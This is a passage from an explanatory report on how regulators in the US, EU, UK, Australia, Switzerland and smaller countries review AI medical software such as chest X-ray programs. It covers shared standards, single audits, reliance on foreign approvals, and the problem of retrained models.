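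The two annual ranges are almost the same, so the model can't show whether the rules save lives overall. Its main inputs are also very uncertain. German authorities recorded an average of only 17 device-related deaths a year between 2005 and 2015, but Gandjour assumed a true figure of 300 to 2,500 based on British and American data. The assumption that the MDR prevents three-quarters of these deaths is not based on measured results.

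### Why the value of a second review is hard to measure

Researchers could measure the benefit of duplicated review by counting how often a second regulator found a serious fault in a device that another had already authorized, but public records rarely allow this. The FDA does not normally publish the applications it turns down, so a fault it finds in a device already on sale in Europe may leave no public trace. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that second reviews find nothing.

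Even devices on the market are hard to compare. In *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026), Ong, Kale and colleagues examined 20 regulators' databases and found that most do not mark which devices use AI. A product may have different names in different countries, and the British register does not disclose device names. Only a few regulators, including the FDA and Japan's PMDA, publish information on the clinical studies they reviewed.

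Regulators could answer part of the question from their own files. The FDA, for example, has examined the holds it placed on applications for one type of radiology software. If it also counted how many of those products already had a CE mark, it would have a first estimate of how often a second review raises problems that the first did not resolve.

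## Shared standards and reliance on foreign approvals

A regulator can avoid repeating some of the work another regulator has done on the same software by adopting the same definitions, requiring the same technical standards, accepting one audit of the maker, giving weight to a foreign assessment of the product, or accepting the foreign decision outright. The table lists these tools by how much of a separate review each replaces, starting with the least.

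| Tool | Example | What it replaces | What stays national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | International principles for machine learning | Conflicting terms and advice | All requirements and decisions |
| Shared standard | ISO 13485, on quality systems | Different rules for the same company procedures | Audits and product reviews |
| Shared audit | Medical Device Single Audit Program | Most routine audits by each regulator | Product reviews |
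| Reliance | Australia's use of FDA clearances | Much of the product review | The decision and any extra checks |
| Mutual recognition | The CE mark within the EU | The whole second review | Supervision after sale |

### Common terms and principles

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a voluntary group whose members include the regulators of the US, the EU, China, Japan, the UK and Australia. It writes model documents, and each member decides whether to use them. The forum defined software as a medical device in 2013 and proposed a way to rank its risk in 2014. The EU's software guidance uses the two factors in that ranking, the seriousness of the illness and the software's part in the decision. The FDA kept classifying software by comparison with earlier devices, so the US and the EU can put the same software in different risk classes even though they share the forum's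 terms.

In January 2025, the IMDRF published ten principles in *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025). According to Al-Faruque and Mezher's *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (2025), they were practically identical to principles that the US, the UK and Canada had issued in 2021. Under the third principle, the data should represent the intended patients well enough for the results to apply to them. The fourth requires makers to keep training and test data independent, since a model tested on the same patients it was trained on will appear to perform better than it does. The seventh is to assess clinicians and software working together, "rather than just the device in isolation". The tenth covers monitoring after release and the risks of retraining.

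The FDA's clearance of CXRDetectAI shows how little these principles constrain a decision. CXRDetectAI's accuracy test included few Black patients and no radiologists using the program, which a strict reader could object to under the third and seventh principles. The FDA presents the principles on its website, in *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*, but they are not binding and set no minimum numbers. The IMDRF describes them as a call to action for regulators and standards organizations.

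IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) gives more detailed advice. It links each principle to steps in a product's life and has appendices on common accuracy measures and on labeling. It could help companies write one file for several regulators, but its use will also be voluntary.

### The international guidance that the FDA withdrew

In 2017 the forum agreed on a document about how to evaluate medical software clinically. The FDA adopted it as its own guidance that December. The EU also took from it three questions about clinical evidence for software, which cover whether the output is medically relevant, accurate and useful.

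The FDA withdrew its version of the guidance on clinical evaluation of software as a medical device (SaMD) on January 7, 2026, a day after it relaxed its policies on wellness products and decision support, Sheppard Mullin reported. The agency gave no reason, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness*. The law firm adds that the guidance had informed the FDA's approach but had not changed what companies had to submit. In *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD*, McCarty (2026) saw a possible connection between the withdrawal and the agency's other relaxations for digital health.

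The immediate effect on companies is probably small. A maker of triage software still compares its product with a predicate in the US, and can still organize its European file around the three questions. But it no longer has an official American document showing that the FDA thinks about evidence in the same terms as European reviewers. The FDA also now promotes the 2025 principles, which cite the 2017 document on clinical evaluation, even though it no longer uses that document as guidance.

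Guidance is easy to adopt because it is not binding, but the FDA can also withdraw it easily. The FDA did not need any other forum member's agreement for the withdrawal.

### One standard for quality systems

Less than four weeks later, the FDA made a more durable move toward international practice. It had long required device makers to have a quality system, but under rules it wrote itself. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) explains that since February 2, 2026, the agency's regulation has incorporated the 2016 edition of ISO 13485. This international standard for device makers' quality systems covers matters such as design changes, suppliers and complaints.

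A company that retrains a chest X-ray model can now follow one basic procedure for approving the change, recording the tests and releasing the new version, and show the same records to American and European reviewers. But a European certificate alone does not satisfy the FDA. The agency kept or added a small set of its own provisions to avoid gaps and conflicts with other US law, according to NSF's *FDA QMSR* (2026). It also still inspects companies itself, under a new process that replaced the old one on the day the regulation took effect, as FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026) notes.

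Because this standard is part of a federal regulation, the FDA would normally have to propose a change and take public comments before abandoning it. This requirement makes the alignment harder to reverse than the withdrawn guidance was, but also harder to update. If ISO publishes a new edition and Europe adopts it first, the two systems will differ again until the FDA amends its rule.

The standard also does not set an accuracy requirement for particular programs. Two companies can follow it equally well, and one may still produce a good chest X-ray program while the other produces a mediocre one.

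### One audit for several regulators

Companies that follow the same standard everywhere may still have to demonstrate compliance to each regulator separately. The Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) reduces this repetition. Its member regulators jointly assess private auditing organizations, which then audit manufacturers and share the reports, according to an IMDRF presentation (2026). The full members are Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States.

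Each member of the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) decides how to use its audits. Canada requires an MDSAP certificate for devices above its lowest class. The FDA accepts the audits in place of its routine inspections but can still inspect a company when it suspects a problem. An auditor may check that a company has a sound procedure for testing a retrained model, but does not decide whether the model is good enough to sell.

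Eight affiliate members use the reports but don't take part in the program's decisions: Argentina, Israel, Kenya, Malaysia, Mexico, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan. Malaysia joined in September 2025, according to its Medical Device Authority. China does not take part in the program, so companies that sell there face a separate inspection system.

The EU is only an official observer of the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), like the UK, Singapore and the World Health Organization (WHO). Observers can comment and suggest alternatives but do not have an equal say in final decisions (Bouchra, 2026). An MDSAP certificate therefore does not replace a notified body's audit, although EU guidance lets notified bodies consider MDSAP reports when they plan surveillance audits. Many auditing organizations are also notified bodies, so one team can sometimes cover both sets of requirements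 in a single visit.

The EU may be moving closer to MDSAP. At the program's forum in Kyoto in June 2026, EU representatives gave updates on a comparison of MDSAP with the MDR and IVDR, and the UK and South Korea showed interest in full membership, according to MedTech Europe (2026). MedTech Europe and COCIR, which represents makers of imaging equipment and health software, want the EU to join fully and count MDSAP certificates toward the CE mark (COCIR's *Technical Regulatory Affairs*). That would remove some duplicate audits, but the notified body would still have to judge the clinical evidence.

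### Australia: foreign evidence, local decision

Reliance goes further than a shared audit because it concerns the product itself. IMDRF's *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026), a manual for regulators, uses the WHO's definition, under which a regulator gives "significant weight" to another's assessment but remains responsible for its own decision.

Australia has relied on foreign approvals for years. Most devices sold there depend on EU certification, according to the Digital Medicine Society. Australia's regulator, the TGA, later added regulators in the US, Canada and Japan to its list of comparable regulators, according to its *Medical device reforms*. Its current guidance, *Use of market authorisation evidence from comparable overseas regulators for medical devices* (2026), also covers Singapore and the UK.

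The evidence a company needs depends on the device's class and on which foreign permission it holds. For a class IIb chest X-ray program with an MDR certificate, the company submits its European quality system certificate and needs no separate proof that anyone assessed the product. If the program has 510(k) clearance instead, the company needs both the FDA's public summary and an MDSAP certificate that covers Australian requirements.

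The Australian product must have the same design, intended purpose, users and indications as the one approved abroad. For example, Annalise Enterprise's US clearance, for sorting X-rays by five findings, could not support an Australian application for a tool that highlights 124 findings, but its broader European certificate could.

The TGA must audit some applications before deciding and may audit any other, for example if it knows of problems with the device. It tells applicants for class IIb devices to have clinical evidence ready in case it asks. The notified body may assess only a sample of class IIb files, so if the TGA doesn't ask, a program can enter the Australian register without either of them having read its full file.

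### Great Britain: one route without review, another with less

Great Britain currently accepts devices that meet the EU's MDR, but only until June 30, 2030, according to a presentation by the MHRA (2026). After that date, companies would have needed separate British certification. According to Law's *UK government confirms indefinite EU CE mark recognition* (2026), the government announced on October 21, 2026, that it would accept such devices indefinitely, in effect shelving the requirement. The change still needs legislation and Parliament's approval, according to EconoTimes' *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices* (2026). Northern Ireland already applies the EU's device regulations.

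Under recognition, a foreign approval replaces the whole second review. The MHRA will not examine a CE-marked X-ray program before sale, although it can investigate incidents and restrict unsafe devices afterward. InnoScot Health's *Indefinite recognition of CE-marked devices* reports that this affects around 90% of devices. The EU does not accept British certification in return.

Future changes in EU law will also affect Britain. If the reform of the MDR lets notified bodies examine fewer files, British patients will use devices that have had less checking, without Parliament having decided on it. The government could end recognition, but that would be difficult once hospitals and companies had come to depend on it.

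For devices approved in Australia, Canada or the US, the UK government plans a reliance route instead. According to Hogan Lovells, this would be a stand-alone way into the market with a streamlined review. The device would need English labeling and a British risk class (McDermott), as well as a UK representative and compliance with British rules on monitoring after sale. According to Hill Dickinson's *MHRA*, the resulting certificate would allow sale in Great Britain but would not be a UKCA mark, the British counterpart of the CE mark.

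As of May 2026, the new regulations were expected to be adopted in December 2026 and come into force in June 2027, with the reliance route starting in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* (2026). A company with only an FDA clearance can't use the route yet.

### Switzerland: a plan for FDA-authorized devices

Mutual recognition can end, as it did between Switzerland and the EU in 2021. Until then, an agreement let device makers on each side sell in the other's market after a single assessment. The EU stopped updating the agreement because of a wider dispute over its institutional relationship with Switzerland, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Public Health's *Medical devices*. Swiss makers became foreign companies under EU law and took on extra obligations. Switzerland still accepts EU assessments unilaterally.

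In November 2022, the Swiss parliament told the government, the Federal Council, to also open the market to devices from outside Europe's system, starting with those the FDA has authorized (Swiss Federal Office of Public Health's *Medical devices legislation*). The Federal Council intends to have private bodies check these devices in a simplified assessment that takes the FDA's work into account. The health office considers the American system only partly comparable to the European one, so the government did not propose accepting FDA decisions outright.

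The plan has moved slowly. In June 2026, the government opened a consultation on revising its therapeutic products law, but Bär & Karrer's *Partial Revision of the Therapeutic Products Act* (2026) does not include FDA-authorized devices among the five main areas it lists.

### When the first approval changes

A foreign approval is a decision about one version of a product at one time, so a country that relies on it has to know what to do if the maker retrains the model or the first regulator withdraws its approval.

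| Route | Is AI software eligible? | New version abroad | First permission withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes; the TGA's lists of accepted evidence make no exception for software | The product must still match its evidence, so a major change may need new evidence | The Australian entry does not end automatically, but the TGA can cancel it |
| Great Britain, CE mark | Yes, if it complies with the MDR | The company can sell it once it has met the EU's rules on changes | The device loses its basis for new sales |
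| Great Britain, planned reliance route | Depends on the final regulations | The device must match the one currently authorized abroad | The device no longer meets that condition |
| Switzerland, planned FDA route | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

The MHRA has said it wants its domestic route to concentrate on products that are first on the market, including AI. A new kind of AI tool may therefore get a full British review, while a familiar triage program relies on a foreign approval.

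The MHRA's *Statement of policy intent* makes it a condition of Britain's reliance route that all aspects of the device be in line with the version currently authorized abroad. This condition suits a hip implant better than software with a predetermined change control plan. Suppose the FDA clears version 1 with such a plan and the company releases version 2 under it six months later. Version 2 is lawful in the US, although the FDA has reviewed the plan but not the new test results. If Britain accepts version 2 automatically, it relies on the company's own tests. If it insists on version 1, British hospitals keep software that American hospitals have replaced.

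Brazil's definition of an "essentially identical" device, which the IMDRF manual recommends as a template, has the same problem. It requires identical results in safety and performance studies, but a retrained model produces new results by design. Regulators could solve this by relying on the change plan as well as the original clearance, provided the company sends them the test results for each update.

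The IMDRF advises regulators to decide in advance whether a device remains eligible after it is withdrawn from the market where it was first approved, and whether the reason for withdrawal matters. If a company stops selling a program in the US because it missed tumors, that should concern Australia's TGA, but a withdrawal because too few US hospitals bought it may be irrelevant to Australian patients.

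### Errors that travel with an approval

In the earlier example, the first regulator missed ten of 50 devices with serious faults. If five other countries accept its decisions without further checks, all ten can reach patients in six countries. Relying on a 510(k) clearance also lengthens the chain of comparisons, since an Australian register entry may depend on an American clearance that itself depends on an older predicate device.

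A regulator may also rely on an approval that itself relied on another regulator's. The TGA accepts a registration from Singapore as evidence, and Singapore has an abridged route for devices that other regulators have approved. An error in one country could in principle pass through a second to a third if each regulator assumed another had done the detailed work. The IMDRF therefore suggests that regulators consider whether to accept only decisions that followed a full review.

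A regulator that relies on a foreign approval is still accountable for its own decision. If a program misses collapsed lungs in Melbourne, Australians will ask the TGA why it allowed the sale, and the FDA does not answer to them. That is a good reason for a regulator to keep the power to demand more evidence, and to use it where foreign evidence is weakest. Asking only for local test results would cost far less than a second full review.

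Monitoring devices after they go on sale can also reveal problems that the first review missed. Australia's joint replacement registry found early that patients with DePuy's ASR metal hip needed repeat surgery unusually often. DePuy withdrew the implant in Australia in December 2009, eight months before its worldwide recall. AI programs have no comparable registry, so a country that accepts a foreign approval of an AI program may not learn that the program performs badly in local hospitals.

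### What reliance offers small regulators

The FDA and the TGA can review a neural network themselves or rely on another regulator's review. A country whose device authority has a handful of staff may have nobody who can assess the software. It would then have to rely on a foreign review, keep the product out, or let it in unchecked.

The WHO has long recommended reliance for this reason, though participation is voluntary. The WHO (2017) listed a basis for reliance and recognition first among the basic pre-sale controls in its model framework for device law, ahead of rules on quality systems and labels. In a presentation, Sillo (2024) of the WHO advised countries with limited capacity to start small and learn by doing, and said they did not need to harmonize their laws first.

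A small authority still has to decide which foreign regulators to rely on. The WHO has published a first interim list of device regulators that can serve as reference points, according to DevelopmentAid's *WHO releases first interim list of regulatory authorities for medical devices*. The WHO also runs a collaborative procedure that lets national authorities use its assessments to register diagnostic tests, and it is extending the procedure to medical devices that experienced regulators have assessed.

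The authority also needs to see the evidence behind a decision. The IMDRF advises regulators to use public information where possible, because agreements to exchange confidential files take time to set up and the larger regulator may not want one. This advice favors reliance on the FDA, which publishes its 510(k) summaries. An authority that relies on a CE mark for class IIb software may have to ask the manufacturer for the data.

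Software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis is a good candidate for this division of work. Lesotho could accept a foreign assessment of how a program such as CAD4TB works and how its maker controls the risks. It could then spend its own money on setting the threshold for its clinics and resetting it after software updates, which no foreign regulator can do for Lesotho.
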